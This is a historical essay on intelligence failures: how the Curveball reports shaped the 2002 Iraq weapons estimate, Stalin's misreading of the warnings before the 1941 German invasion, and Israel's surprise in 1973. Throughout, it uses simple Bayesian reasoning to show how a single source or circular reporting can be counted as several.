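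American analysts had reasons to suspect Iraq. It had concealed much of its weapons work before the Gulf War of 1991, and American agencies had badly underestimated that work. The commission accepted that hidden weapons were a reasonable hypothesis but found that over time the hypothesis had "hardened into a presumption". Curveball's story also matched what American specialists already believed about biological weapons in general. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that the specialists expected such programmes to move from large fixed plants to smaller, mobile ones, and called this expectation "a built-in bias".

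There were also warnings about Curveball himself. Early in 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service that received his reports told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. WINPAC's analysts saw these messages, but most analysts at other agencies did not, so when those agencies agreed with the CIA about Curveball, they did so without much of the evidence against him. WINPAC was in the best position to stop his reports at this stage, because it had both the reports and the warnings.

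### The October 2002 estimate

In December 2000 the agencies wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had made biological agents, but added that they could not confirm it. In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by all the American intelligence agencies, they wrote with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons. Suspicious factories and gaps in Iraq's declarations contributed to the change, but most of the new evidence came from Curveball. Three other people had each supplied one report on mobile facilities.

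In the estimate, the agencies attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources, without explaining that one man had supplied nearly all the detail. They described him as an Iraqi defector they considered "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought somebody had established his honesty. The agencies also did not disclose that they had never had direct access to him, or that the Germans had trouble handling him.

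A State Department analyst later concluded that, without Curveball, the agencies could honestly have said only that Iraq had a motive to build mobile factories and was trying to buy suitable parts. If analysts had tested the estimate this way in 2002, they would have found it hard to justify "high confidence". The commission thought such a broad conclusion should probably not have rested on one unvetted source, even if nobody had found a reason to doubt him.

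One analyst told the commission that much of the agencies' confidence about chemical weapons depended on their confidence about biological weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence calls it "layering" when analysts build one assessment on another without carrying over the uncertainty. The agencies concluded that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons largely because they thought it might have been moving some in the spring of 2002. They thought so largely because a certain kind of tanker truck had appeared at the depots, but such a truck could also have been there in case of fire. If an analyst is 70 per cent sure of each of three steps, given the step before, there is only about a 34 per cent chance that all three are right.

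Neither inquiry found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements about weapons, although a Pentagon policy office was producing its own analysis of Iraq's links to al-Qaida at the time.

### Counting one source as several

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Iraq has mobile factories, or odds of 3 to 7. The analyst then receives a report that is four times as likely if the factories exist as if they don't. By Bayes' theorem, the odds become 12 to 7, or about 63 per cent. A second report of the same strength from an independent source raises the odds to 48 to 7, and a third raises them to 192 to 7, or about 96 per cent.

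If one man wrote all three reports, the second and third add almost no evidence, because he is about as likely to repeat a false story as a true one. The analyst should therefore multiply the odds that the story is true by four only once.

| Reports received | Belief if the sources are independent | Belief if one source wrote them all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| One | 63% | 63% |
| Two | 87% | 63% |
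| Three | 96% | 63% |

The last column is slightly too strict, since a man who keeps a complicated story consistent for a year deserves a little more trust than he did at first. But the opposite mistake, treating his reports as independent, grows quickly with the number of reports. If an analyst treated 100 reports as independent, and each was only 5 per cent more likely if the factories existed than if they didn't, the probability that they existed would still rise from 30 to about 98 per cent.

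Few analysts do this calculation, but readers can get the same impression without it. The president received short intelligence articles every morning, and the WMD Commission found that in a "daily drumbeat" on one subject, the articles seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source.

Curveball's information also reached the CIA by more than one route. Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when the same information returns through a different channel and looks like confirmation. At a meeting in 2001, several allied services judged the core of his reporting reliable, and a CIA official later cited their judgment as one reason to trust him. But the services were all evaluating the same man, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

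In April and May 2003, after the invasion, troops in Iraq found two unusual trailers, and a CIA paper that May presented them as probable biological weapons plants. When officials showed Curveball photographs of the trailers, he identified components similar to those he had described. The trailers and his account thus appeared to confirm each other. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the war, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen.

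None of the other three sources provided sound confirmation either. One, a second asylum seeker, contradicted his own report in October 2003, but Defense HUMINT never recalled or corrected the report. The commission also counts another source as problematic, though its details about him remain secret. American agencies had already identified the third as a fabricator.

### A warning in a separate document

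This man was an Iraqi major who defected in late 2001. The Iraqi National Congress brought him to the Defense Intelligence Agency in February 2002, and he said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories for biological research. His debriefer believed that he was embellishing and that somebody had coached him. Defense HUMINT nevertheless called him reliable in its report, left out the debriefer's doubts and mentioned that he had passed a lie-detector test.

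In May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a notice that the major's information was unreliable and partly invented. It did not recall the original report or attach the notice to it, so an analyst who later found the report had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from the same man, which was not always obvious. By July analysts were using his information again. It appeared in the October estimate and then in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003.

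A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check that speech. He said nothing because he did not realise the information came from the major. CIA officers had deliberately left the warnings off reports from Soviet double agents. In this case someone had written a warning, but the readers who needed it never saw it together with the report.

### Doubts inside the CIA

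In the autumn of 2002 the CIA again asked the Germans for access to Curveball. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, had lunch with a BND representative in late September or early October. According to Drumheller, the German called Curveball "crazy", said he had suffered a nervous breakdown, and worried that he was a fabricator. The German added that the BND would deny all this if anyone asked officially. But according to Prados's summary of the memoir by George Tenet, the CIA's director, the German told the CIA years later that he had never called Curveball a fabricator and had warned only that Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify.

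Drumheller says he passed the warning to three offices but considered it "no big deal". He assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence for the mobile factories. John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, has since objected that such a warning should have gone into a formal written notice at once, possibly before the October estimate came out.

On 19 December one of McLaughlin's assistants held a meeting to determine how far the CIA trusted Curveball. Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, argued that nobody had vetted him. His reports had improved while he needed help to settle in Germany and had dried up once he could stay. She also pointed out that the supposed confirmation showed only that he had been to the places he described. A WINPAC analyst replied that his reports were detailed, accurate and supported by another source, and questioned whether Henoch knew them well enough to judge.

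Henoch was evaluating Curveball himself, while the analyst was evaluating his information. The assistant had to choose between them and sided with the analyst, whom he considered the expert on the case. In his summary the next day, he listed five reasons to believe Curveball, but also mentioned that questions remained and that the Germans might be lowering their opinion of Curveball.

Henoch says that around the same time she took her doubts to James Pavitt, the head of the CIA's clandestine service, who told her that analysts should make the judgement. Pavitt did not recall the meeting but agreed with the principle. Like Defense HUMINT, he was relying on analysts to validate a source when they could evaluate only what the source had said.

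On 20 December the BND again refused access but allowed the Americans to use the information publicly if they protected the source. Senior CIA officials took this as a sign that the Germans trusted the reports. Five BND officials gave a different account in *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* (Drogin and Goetz, 2005), accusing the CIA and the Bush administration of exaggerating the claims. Curveball's handlers said they had told American officials that his information was "not proven".

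### Powell's speech

Powell and his staff spent several days at CIA headquarters removing doubtful claims from the speech. The State Department's intelligence bureau listed 38 items in a draft as weak or unsubstantiated, and the drafters removed or corrected 28 of them. A State Department official remembered a rule against including anything from a single source, though some CIA staff had never heard of it. The rule could not have kept Curveball's claims out, because the speech cited four sources for the mobile factories.

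On 27 January the CIA's station in Germany told headquarters that the BND had been unable to verify Curveball's information, and that using it on such an important subject needed "the most serious consideration". Drumheller says he crossed the Curveball material out of the draft and told McLaughlin that the man might be a fabricator. By his account, McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true."

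McLaughlin told the commission that he remembered no such meeting, that it was not in his calendar, and that he would never have let Powell use the material if he had heard such doubts. Henoch and Pavitt both remembered Drumheller telling them about the conversation, which supports his account but is not independent evidence. McLaughlin did recall asking the WINPAC analyst about Curveball and receiving strong assurances.

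The night before the speech, Tenet called Drumheller to get another foreign service's phone number. Drumheller says he used the call to mention problems with the German reporting, and that Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet says they did not discuss Curveball, and that nobody told him of any concerns until well after the main fighting in Iraq had ended.

The commission did not establish whose memory was right. It was confident that McLaughlin had heard of the doubts somehow, but less sure that he had heard them in full. It also noticed that the criticism became milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the agency. In the passages the commission quotes from an email for McLaughlin's assistant, Henoch wrote that the Germans could not vouch for the information, but did not mention that one of them had suspected a fabrication. If Drumheller is right, the CIA's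 leaders ignored a serious warning. Tenet and McLaughlin's account would mean that a senior officer had such a warning for four months and did not put it in a form that they would have had to answer.

Another warning stopped at a lower level. On 4 February, the specialist who had met Curveball read the draft speech and emailed the deputy chief of the CIA's task force on Iraqi weapons. He questioned Curveball's reliability and pointed out that the agencies had already judged another source, the major, to be a fabricator. The deputy chief replied that the war would happen regardless of what Curveball had said, and that "the Powers That Be" probably did not care whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. He added that they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning if the specialist honestly had reservations. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* found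 no evidence that anyone sent such a warning.

The deputy chief later told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he had been trying to calm a friend, whose objections everyone had heard many times. He thought the word "fabricator" was an exaggeration. He believed that if there had been a real notice, WINPAC would have known about it, and the analysts would not have used the material without first resolving the specialist's concerns.

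On 5 February Powell told the Security Council about an eyewitness who had supervised one of the factories and seen the fatal accident. He then described three more sources who supported the story, including the major.

### Taking the reports back

After the invasion, investigators found the people Curveball had named as the designers of the mobile factories. None of them knew who he was. His office had fired him in 1995, the year he said its secret programme began. Travel records showed he had been outside Iraq when the accident supposedly happened.

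By the end of October 2003, the WINPAC analysts who had investigated Curveball's story thought all of it was false. Other analysts still defended him, and the CIA's managers did not want to disown him before questioning him directly. The Los Angeles Times reports that one analyst who argued that Curveball had lied was accused of "making waves" and had to leave the office. In March 2004 the Germans finally allowed the CIA to interview him, and he could not explain the wall. The CIA recalled his reports in May, more than a year after the war began.

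Recalling the reports did not correct the assessments based on them. In 2005 the agencies still had no electronic system that recorded which sources each finished assessment used, so they could not easily trace everything that depended on Curveball.

### Directives 203 and 206

In 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued two directives that addressed many of these faults, and it revised both in 2015. Directive 206 governs source labels and requires analysts to cite the reports behind an assessment. Directive 203, which sets the analytic standards, requires them to separate facts from judgements, explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives and say when a judgement has changed from earlier assessments. It also encourages them to summarise the strengths and weaknesses of their sources as a whole and to say which ones matter most to the main conclusions.

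Under these rules, the passage on mobile factories in the 2002 estimate might have read like this:

> We judge that Iraq probably has mobile facilities for making biological agents. This is a stronger judgement than we made in 2000. It depends almost entirely on one Iraqi asylum seeker. We have not been able to question him, and his handlers find him unreliable. We have found no such facilities in satellite photographs. Three other people have each supplied one report, and we consider one of these people a fabricator.

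A reader of this passage could hardly have mistaken Curveball for several sources, and the analysts might have hesitated over "probably" while writing it. But the directives apply to what analysts write, and cannot make a foreign service give access to its informant. An analyst who believed Curveball could also have followed the rules and still described him too favourably. In December 2000 the agencies told their readers, without any directive, that they were relying on a single source, but they dropped the warning two years later.

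The review of Powell's speech gives some indirect evidence that visible warnings help, since the drafters acted on 28 of the 38 items that the State Department's analysts had marked. Curveball's claims survived partly because the CIA's doubts about him never reached Powell. It is much harder to find evidence that the directives themselves have made American assessments more accurate. A reviewer can easily check whether an assessment describes its sources, but to measure accuracy someone would have to compare many judgements from before and after 2007, on questions of about equal difficulty, with what turned out to be true.

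Defense HUMINT had already made a simpler change by the time the WMD Commission reported. When it identifies a fabricator, it now reissues that person's earlier reports with the warning attached electronically, so analysts no longer have to remember a separate notice. The citations that directive 206 requires should then help an agency look for finished assessments that relied on the fabricator.

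## Leaders who read the raw reports: Stalin in 1941 and the Pentagon in 2002

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with at least three million soldiers. The invasion caught the Red Army unprepared, although Soviet agents had been reporting the build-up for months and Joseph Stalin had read many of their reports himself. The reports passed through very few people before reaching Stalin, so he did the analyst's work as well as the leader's. Colin Powell, by contrast, heard Curveball's story only after several offices had handled it and dropped the doubts.

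In 2002 a policy office in the Pentagon did something similar on a much smaller scale. American intelligence agencies were already studying whether Iraq was working with al-Qaeda. The office's staff reviewed the raw reports themselves, reached a stronger conclusion than the agencies had, and presented it to White House officials.

### From Berlin to Stalin's desk

According to the Russian historian Meltyukhov in *Stalin's Missed Chance*, at least five Soviet organisations collected intelligence abroad, and the analysts in Moscow who had to make sense of it were weak. The Soviet Union had no equivalent of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence for the state security service, recalls in a 1970 memoir (Fitin, 2015, *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*) that his directorate sent its military information to army intelligence, and the most important items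 directly to Stalin and two of his closest colleagues.

On 16 June 1941 Fitin's officers in Berlin reported that Germany was about to attack. Stalin summoned Fitin and his chief the next day and did not offer them a seat. When he remarked that Germany was apparently planning to invade, they kept silent, because three days earlier the state news agency had announced that Germany was observing its non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union. Stalin then asked what kind of man the source was, and Fitin described a well-informed German in the Air Ministry who opposed the Nazis. Stalin said "Disinformation!" and dismissed them.

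Fitin remembered that the message gave the date as 22 June, but he may have added the date in hindsight. In *On the Eve of Nazi Invasion*, the military historian Gavrilov quotes a published report of 17 June, apparently the same message, according to which the attack could come "at any time".

Stalin's question was a sensible one that any service validating a source would ask. But only the collectors could answer it, and no independent analyst could compare their answer with the other evidence. Fitin and his chief telegraphed Berlin to check the report, but the war began before they got a reply.

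### How Golikov sorted the warnings

Filipp Golikov took over Soviet military intelligence in July 1940 from Ivan Proskurov, who had insisted on telling Stalin the truth. David Murphy, a retired CIA officer, compared the two men in a 2005 book based on published Soviet documents. According to *What Stalin Knew*, Steury's (2006) review of the book, Murphy found that Golikov suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's expectations, above all his certainty that Hitler would not attack until he had dealt with Britain.

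In his best-known report, of 20 March 1941, Golikov did this without hiding the evidence. He listed several possible German plans of attack, including one close to the real plan. But he in effect judged each source by whether its report agreed with Stalin. He concluded that Germany would most likely attack after it had beaten Britain or made peace with it, and that rumours and documents predicting war that spring were disinformation from British or perhaps German intelligence.

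In June Golikov counted 120 to 122 German divisions facing the Soviet Union, which Gavrilov considers roughly correct. But Golikov placed another 122 to 126 opposite Britain, so the force in the east looked like less than half of the German army. Soviet intelligence had overestimated German strength for years. At the end of 1938 it credited Germany with 7,300 tanks, but eight months later the Germans had fewer than 3,500. If Golikov's total was also too high, he had to assign nonexistent divisions to some location, and the Channel coast fit Stalin's theory.

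Meltyukhov judges Golikov more kindly, because the evidence in March was contradictory and only later events showed which parts were true. Roberts (2018), in *Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism*, also denies that Stalin made his services agree with him. Stalin let contrary reports keep coming, even when he covered one in obscenities. But he hardly needed to order his officers to agree, because they had reason to fear contradicting him. In 1938 and 1939 Moscow had recalled almost all the security service's station chiefs from abroad, and many of them fell victim to the purges. Proskurov had lost his post, and in October 1941 the regime shot him. General Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, later recalled that anyone who told Stalin plainly he was wrong might leave the building "to have coffee with Beria", who ran the secret police (passage reproduced by the history website Weapons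 and Warfare).

### The German cover stories

The Germans could not hide an army of this size, so they supplied other reasons for it to be there.

| Cover story | What it explained | How it reached Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Germany would soon invade Britain | The general preparations for a campaign | Simulated preparations in France and Norway |
| The troops were in the east to escape British bombing | The build-up in Poland | Two letters from Hitler to Stalin, if they are genuine |
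| The troops would attack the British in the Middle East | The build-up in south-eastern Europe | Rumours meant for Soviet spies |
| Hitler would issue an ultimatum before he attacked | The whole build-up | Trusted agents in Berlin and a double agent |

Murphy printed the two letters from Russian sources. In one, Hitler gave his word of honour as head of state that he would not attack. Steury accepts that some readers will doubt the letters but thinks they are hard to dismiss out of hand.

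The ultimatum story probably did the most damage. According to Gavrilov, Hitler's circle never discussed an ultimatum as a real plan. The story reached Moscow through a double agent, Orests Berlings, but also through two of the best Soviet sources in Berlin, codenamed Corsican and Starshina. Starshina, the Air Ministry source Fitin vouched for on 17 June, was honest and well placed, and he passed on both the planted story and the true warning. Stalin could not have distinguished the two by checking Starshina's character. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, got much of his information from the German embassy there and so also repeated some of its disinformation.

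Stalin could also believe the story without ignoring the troops. A government that wanted to extort grain or territory would bring up tanks, aircraft and fuel much as an invader would, so most new sightings fitted both explanations. And if Hitler was going to make demands first, Stalin could expect a further warning and a chance to negotiate. That gave him a reason to wait, which helped the Germans.

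False details also discredited true reports. On 29 December 1940 the Soviet military attaché in Berlin reported that Hitler had ordered preparations for war with the Soviet Union. Hitler had in fact signed the plan eleven days earlier. But the attaché also said that war would come in March, and his source later added that Germany expected to defeat Britain first. Hitler's directive instead called for preparations to be complete by 15 May and for the defeat of the Soviet Union even if Britain was still fighting. Stephen Kotkin, a biographer of Stalin, told the Hoover Institution (2018) that Stalin recognised some of the falsehoods in his intelligence and so came to doubt whole reports.

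By 21 June, at least fourteen specific dates reported for the invasion had passed without an attack. Some of these reports may have been correct when the agents sent them, because the Germans postponed the invasion. Even so, each missed date made the next one harder to believe.

Stalin had better grounds for suspecting the British, who wanted the Soviet Union in the war. In May 1941 Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, flew to Britain hoping to arrange a peace, and Roberts writes that the British spread rumours that he was seeking an alliance against Moscow. When they warned Stalin of a German attack, he took the warning as another attempt to manipulate him. He was right about their motive, but the warning was accurate. CIA officers later made a similar mistake about Nosenko.

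### Deception or self-deception

Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the Soviet Union, blamed Stalin for ignoring clear warnings. Barton Whaley, whose collection of deceptions Heuer used, argued instead in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973) that the Germans achieved surprise through a campaign of deception. Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott think Stalin was paranoid, trusted Hitler and could not bear uncertainty. Roberts disputes their account and considers the mistake rational. Germany had lost the First World War fighting on two fronts, and Stalin assumed that Hitler would be as careful as he was.

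The British experience supports Whaley. Many British officials also believed that Hitler would present an ultimatum, and some kept believing it after decrypted German messages pointed to an attack. They did not fear Stalin or share his theories about capitalist plots, which suggests that the ultimatum story could have misled a more open-minded government than his.

But by mid-June some of the evidence no longer fitted blackmail well. Soviet border forces had caught German agents with orders to report after their missions to German troops on Soviet soil, and intelligence officers had reported that a surprise attack might come without an ultimatum. A careful analyst would have given these items more weight than another count of tanks. On 21 June, however, Stalin dismissed a report that the attack would come the next day. He wrote on it that it was a British provocation and ordered his staff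 to find and punish its author. German deception probably explains much of his confusion in the spring, but in the last week he kept believing the planted story largely because he wanted it to be true and had frightened the people who might have argued with him.

The warnings were also less clear than they now look. By one count, there were 87 separate, credible warnings, but Steury points out that some of the German movements Murphy treats as signs of invasion may have had other causes. Meltyukhov adds that the editors of the Soviet documents mostly chose reports that later events confirmed, so anyone who reads only those collections will see a much more consistent picture than Stalin did. Meltyukhov also argues, controversially, that Stalin was planning to attack Germany, but his point about the selection does not depend on that claim.

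Believing the date would not have saved the Red Army either. Late on 21 June Stalin allowed an order warning that Germany might attack on the 22nd or 23rd. It reached the armies in Belorussia at about half past two in the morning, roughly an hour before the invasion. Stalin had told his planners to expect the main blow in Ukraine, but it fell further north, and Soviet commanders were not sure of this until the fifth day. Soviet intelligence had never clearly told them where the attack would come. Roberts thinks the worse failure was overconfidence, since Stalin and his generals expected to stop the Germans at the frontier whenever they came.

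Hitler made a similar mistake. His staff mostly gave him reports that matched his low opinion of the Red Army. In 1942 he told the Finnish leader, Marshal Mannerheim, that he had not known how many tanks the Red Army had, but that he would have invaded anyway.

### The Pentagon's own assessment

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, had a few of his staff re-examine old intelligence on terrorist groups and the states that might support them. Feith's office made policy and was not responsible for producing intelligence. An analyst on loan from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) found reports of contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda that she thought the CIA had neglected. When the CIA published a cautious paper on the subject in June 2002, Feith's staff advised officials to read it for its content and ignore the CIA's interpretation.

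That summer they turned their findings into a briefing, which they gave to Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, on 8 August and to George Tenet, the CIA's director, a week later. On 16 September they briefed Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, and Lewis Libby, the vice president's chief of staff. They described a "mature, symbiotic relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaeda, with some indications that Iraq might have helped with the September 11 attacks. The intelligence agencies agreed that there had been contacts and took reports of training seriously, but they had not found such a relationship.

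The briefers' list of known contacts also included a meeting in Prague in April 2001 between Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers, and an Iraqi intelligence officer. The Czech service had the report from a single source, and the CIA and the FBI could not confirm it. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks concluded in 2004 that the evidence did not support the report.

One slide, which the briefers left out when they saw Tenet, accused the agencies of demanding the kind of proof a court would need and of underestimating how hard Iraq and al-Qaeda would try to hide their relationship. It added that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The first complaint was fair to raise, since intelligence seldom meets a court's standard. The second was riskier, because it allowed people to treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment, as the CIA's weapons analysts were doing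 with the mobile factories.

### The inspector general's finding

In February 2007 the Defense Department's acting inspector general, Thomas Gimble, reported that the office had broken no law and that its superiors had authorised its work. But he called the work "inappropriate", because the staff had in effect produced intelligence assessments without clearly showing senior officials where these differed from the agencies' consensus.

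Feith's successor, Eric Edelman, rejected the finding. The deputy defense secretary had asked for the work, and Edelman considered it a critique of intelligence, which policymakers are entitled to make. He also argued that the people who heard it knew it differed from the CIA's view, since that was the purpose of the exercise. Feith said officials should challenge the agencies, and cited the agencies' errors on Iraq's weapons as the reason.

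Some evidence supports this defence. After the August briefing, Feith's staff met CIA and DIA analysts to go through a draft paper on Iraq and terrorism, and the analysts changed some passages. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in 2004 that none of the analysts it interviewed had felt pressure to change their conclusions about Iraq and terrorism. Some said that policymakers' questions had led them back to reports they had overlooked, and the committee thought this had improved the CIA's work.

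But Gimble did not object to the staff asking questions. When they met the analysts, somebody who knew the sources could answer. At the White House the staff presented conclusions, and no CIA analyst was there to say that the claim of a Prague meeting depended on one informant. The staff also left the slide containing their criticism out of Tenet's version, which made it harder for him to reply. If they had put the CIA's judgement beside their own on each slide, they could have made the same argument and given Hadley and Libby a better chance of evaluating it.

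### How close analysts should be to leaders

Since 1949, when Sherman Kent published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, Americans have argued about how close intelligence analysts should be to policymakers. Kent was a Yale historian who had worked in wartime intelligence and later ran the CIA's office for national estimates. He wanted analysts close enough to get guidance about what policymakers needed, but not so close that they lost their objectivity. He thought at the time that being too far away was the greater danger, though people often remember him as an advocate of distance.

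Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had also worked in intelligence, reviewed the book that year and thought Kent still kept analysts too far from decisions. He complained that Kent's analysts would pile up facts for other officials, as if their job were to predict events that the United States could not change. Kendall wanted analysts to work directly for elected leaders and improve the "pictures" of the world on which those leaders based their choices, including by showing them where American action could make a difference.

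Robert Gates made a more practical case for closeness in the 1980s, when he managed the CIA's analysts. He argued that they could not be useful or timely unless they were "down in the trenches with the policymakers" and knew what those officials were trying to do. At his confirmation hearings in 1991, several former analysts accused him of politicisation, or distorting intelligence to suit a policy or a leader. They said he had slanted papers on the Soviet Union to suit William Casey, then the CIA's director. Gates denied it, and the Senate confirmed him.

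Later studies suggest that the distance between analysts and policymakers matters less than the two sides assumed. In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), Joshua Rovner compared several American disputes and found that presidents pressured the agencies mainly when they had publicly committed themselves to a controversial policy and needed intelligence to help sell it. How closely analysts worked with them explained much less. Paul Pillar, who was the senior American analyst for the Middle East before the Iraq war, described a subtler effect in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006. Officials repeatedly asked for material on Iraq and al-Qaeda, and analysts spent a lot of time supplying it. This can distort the picture even if nobody falsifies anything, because a service that searches hard for one kind of report will find more of them, including more false ones.

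### What the two cases show about distance

One concern is that analysts who work closely with a leader may come to share his expectations and so pass on planted reports that match them. Kendall and Gates would worry more about analysts who keep their distance, because they do not know what the leader believes and so cannot tell him which of his beliefs an enemy may have planted. If he finds their papers unhelpful, he may interpret the raw reports himself.

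Golikov fits the first prediction closely, since he knew what Stalin believed and graded the evidence by it. Fitin comes nearer to the second. He gave Stalin an accurate warning and a good account of the source, but apparently didn't argue why Hitler might attack without making demands first. Kendall would have wanted him to make that argument, but he could have been killed for making it in Stalin's office. Kent, Kendall and Gates were all writing about a country where an analyst who contradicts the president risks his influence or his next promotion, but not his life. Without that safety, neither closeness nor distance works as they intended.

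In 2002 both predictions came partly true. Feith's staff worked for officials who favoured removing Saddam Hussein, and they reached the conclusion that best supported removing him. But they started the work because they thought the CIA's analysis was too timid, which is the kind of breakdown Gates wanted to prevent. The case is weaker evidence about planted reports, because nobody has shown that an enemy planted the reports the staff used.

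The agencies' independence did not protect them from false reports either. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a captured trainer of Islamist fighters, told interrogators that Iraq had taught al-Qaeda members to use chemical and biological weapons. His claim, like Curveball's, went through the regular channels. DIA analysts wrote in February 2002 that he was probably misleading his questioners, but the CIA went on using the claim. Powell repeated it to the Security Council a year later, and al-Libi withdrew it in 2004.

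Winston Churchill's example also makes it hard to conclude that leaders should never read raw reports. He disliked relying on summaries, so he had decrypted German messages brought to him. At the end of March 1941 he read that Germany had started moving three armoured divisions from Romania to southern Poland once Yugoslavia seemed to be under its control, then cancelled the move after a coup in Belgrade. He concluded that Hitler meant to attack the Soviet Union. The Joint Intelligence Committee did not reach that view until June. This account comes from Churchill's own memoirs, but his letter to Stalin of 3 April, which Gavrilov quotes, supports it.

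Churchill had two advantages over Stalin. The Germans did not know he was reading these messages and so had no reason to plant anything in them, and he had analysts who could safely tell him he was wrong. He could not tell Stalin about the messages without risking exposure of the codebreaking, so he sent the warning without revealing its source. It reached Moscow on 19 April, and Stalin took it for a provocation.

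## Israel in 1973 and 2023: warning that depended on one analytic service

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on the afternoon of 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Most of Israel's soldiers were reservists, and the army had only begun to call them up that morning. Israel's ministers relied on the research department of military intelligence, the only body in the country that produced intelligence assessments, rather than sorting the raw reports themselves as Stalin had. Until the morning of the attack, the department told them that war was unlikely.

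On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, led an attack across the border into Israel in which nearly 1,200 people died and the attackers took 251 hostages. By then more than one Israeli agency assessed Hamas, and military intelligence had an office whose job was to challenge its estimates. The attack still surprised Israel's leaders, so it is a rough test of the reforms that followed 1973.

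### The conception

The Agranat Commission (1974), an official inquiry headed by Israel's chief justice, found that military intelligence had clung to an assumption known as "the conception". Under this assumption, Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel from the air and paralyse the main airfields, and Syria would not launch an all-out war without Egypt. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), analysts also expected Egypt to wait for Scud missiles, which could deter Israel from bombing the Egyptian interior.

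This belief was reasonable when the analysts adopted it. Much of the evidence came from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's previous president, who worked for the new president, Anwar Sadat, and spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. But in the autumn of 1972 Sadat decided to fight a limited war without the aircraft. His army would cross the Suez Canal and stay under the protection of its anti-aircraft missiles. Analysts kept checking whether Egypt had its long-range bombers, which Sadat no longer needed. Because the analysts already held the conception, Egypt only had to avoid disturbing it.

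The army depended on the analysts more than it should have. Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, had promised it enough warning of an all-out war to call up the reserves in an orderly way. The commission found no grounds for the promise. Because the army believed it, it had no detailed plan for the regular troops to hold both fronts alone after a surprise attack.

### The fourth exercise

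Egypt moved its army up to the canal under cover of an exercise. It had held large drills in 1971, 1972 and May 1973, and Zeira told the commission that an officer who studies such a build-up for the fourth time sees "data of a drill" (The Times of Israel, *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*). To reassure the Israelis, Egypt also invited officers to apply for leave to visit Mecca, sent some reservists home two days before the attack, and had soldiers swim and fish along the canal.

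Zeira had also been right about the previous warning. In the spring of 1973 Marwan and other sources reported that Egypt would attack in May, and David Elazar, the chief of staff, put the army on alert. Zeira thought war unlikely, and none came. Some historians believe that Sadat intended to attack but postponed it, in which case Zeira was right partly by luck. But ministers saw that he had been right and that the alert had cost a lot of money.

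Three harmless exercises are weak evidence that a fourth will be harmless. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate for someone with no other information. If something has happened on all of *n* occasions, its chance of happening next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After three harmless exercises this comes to four in five, which leaves a one in five chance of war. Zeira had other information, so he could reasonably have put the chance of war lower. But on 5 October his department still rated it as "low" and even "lower than low", although the forces at the front were larger than ever.

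Warnings had been arriving for days. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan told Golda Meir, the prime minister, in person that the Syrian army was in position to attack. On 1 and 3 October Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Israel's Southern Command, wrote that the Egyptian exercise might conceal preparations for war, but his superior did not forward the papers. American analysts also missed the signs. Heuer cites a secret American review which found that they had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's rather than considering the accumulated evidence as a whole.

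Marwan warned of war on 1 October and again on the night of the 5th, when he met the head of the Mossad in London. At about half past four the next morning, Zeira finally told the army that war would start at six that evening, but it started at about two. Zeira had never been sure of Marwan, and years later he argued that Marwan was an Egyptian double agent. The false alarm in May and the wrong hour are consistent with that theory, but also with an honest spy whose information was slightly out of date, since Egypt and Syria had settled on two o'clock only a few days before the attack. A double agent would also have had little reason to warn Israel at all, because the warning let Israel start mobilising several hours before the attack.

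### Silence from the listening devices

Israel had a secret system, called the "special means", for listening to Egyptian military communications. Menachem Digli, who ran collection for military intelligence, repeatedly asked Zeira to switch it on in the days before the war, and Zeira refused, according to Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*. Zeira feared that using the devices would lead the Egyptians to discover them. Digli testified that Zeira allowed their use only on the day before the attack (Israel National News).

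Elazar and Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, apparently thought the devices were already working. Raz's *The Voice is Dayan's Voice* examines whether Zeira deliberately misled them. Historians still disagree about exactly what the two men asked Zeira and what he answered.

The misunderstanding mattered because silence from a working device is evidence against war. Suppose a minister puts the chance of war at 20 per cent and believes the devices would pick up the preparations four times out of five. If they are on and report nothing, then by Bayes' theorem the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If they are off, it remains 20 per cent. A minister who wrongly believed they were on would put the chance at 5 per cent instead of 20, even though nobody had given him a false report about Egypt.

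### Agranat's verdict and the reforms

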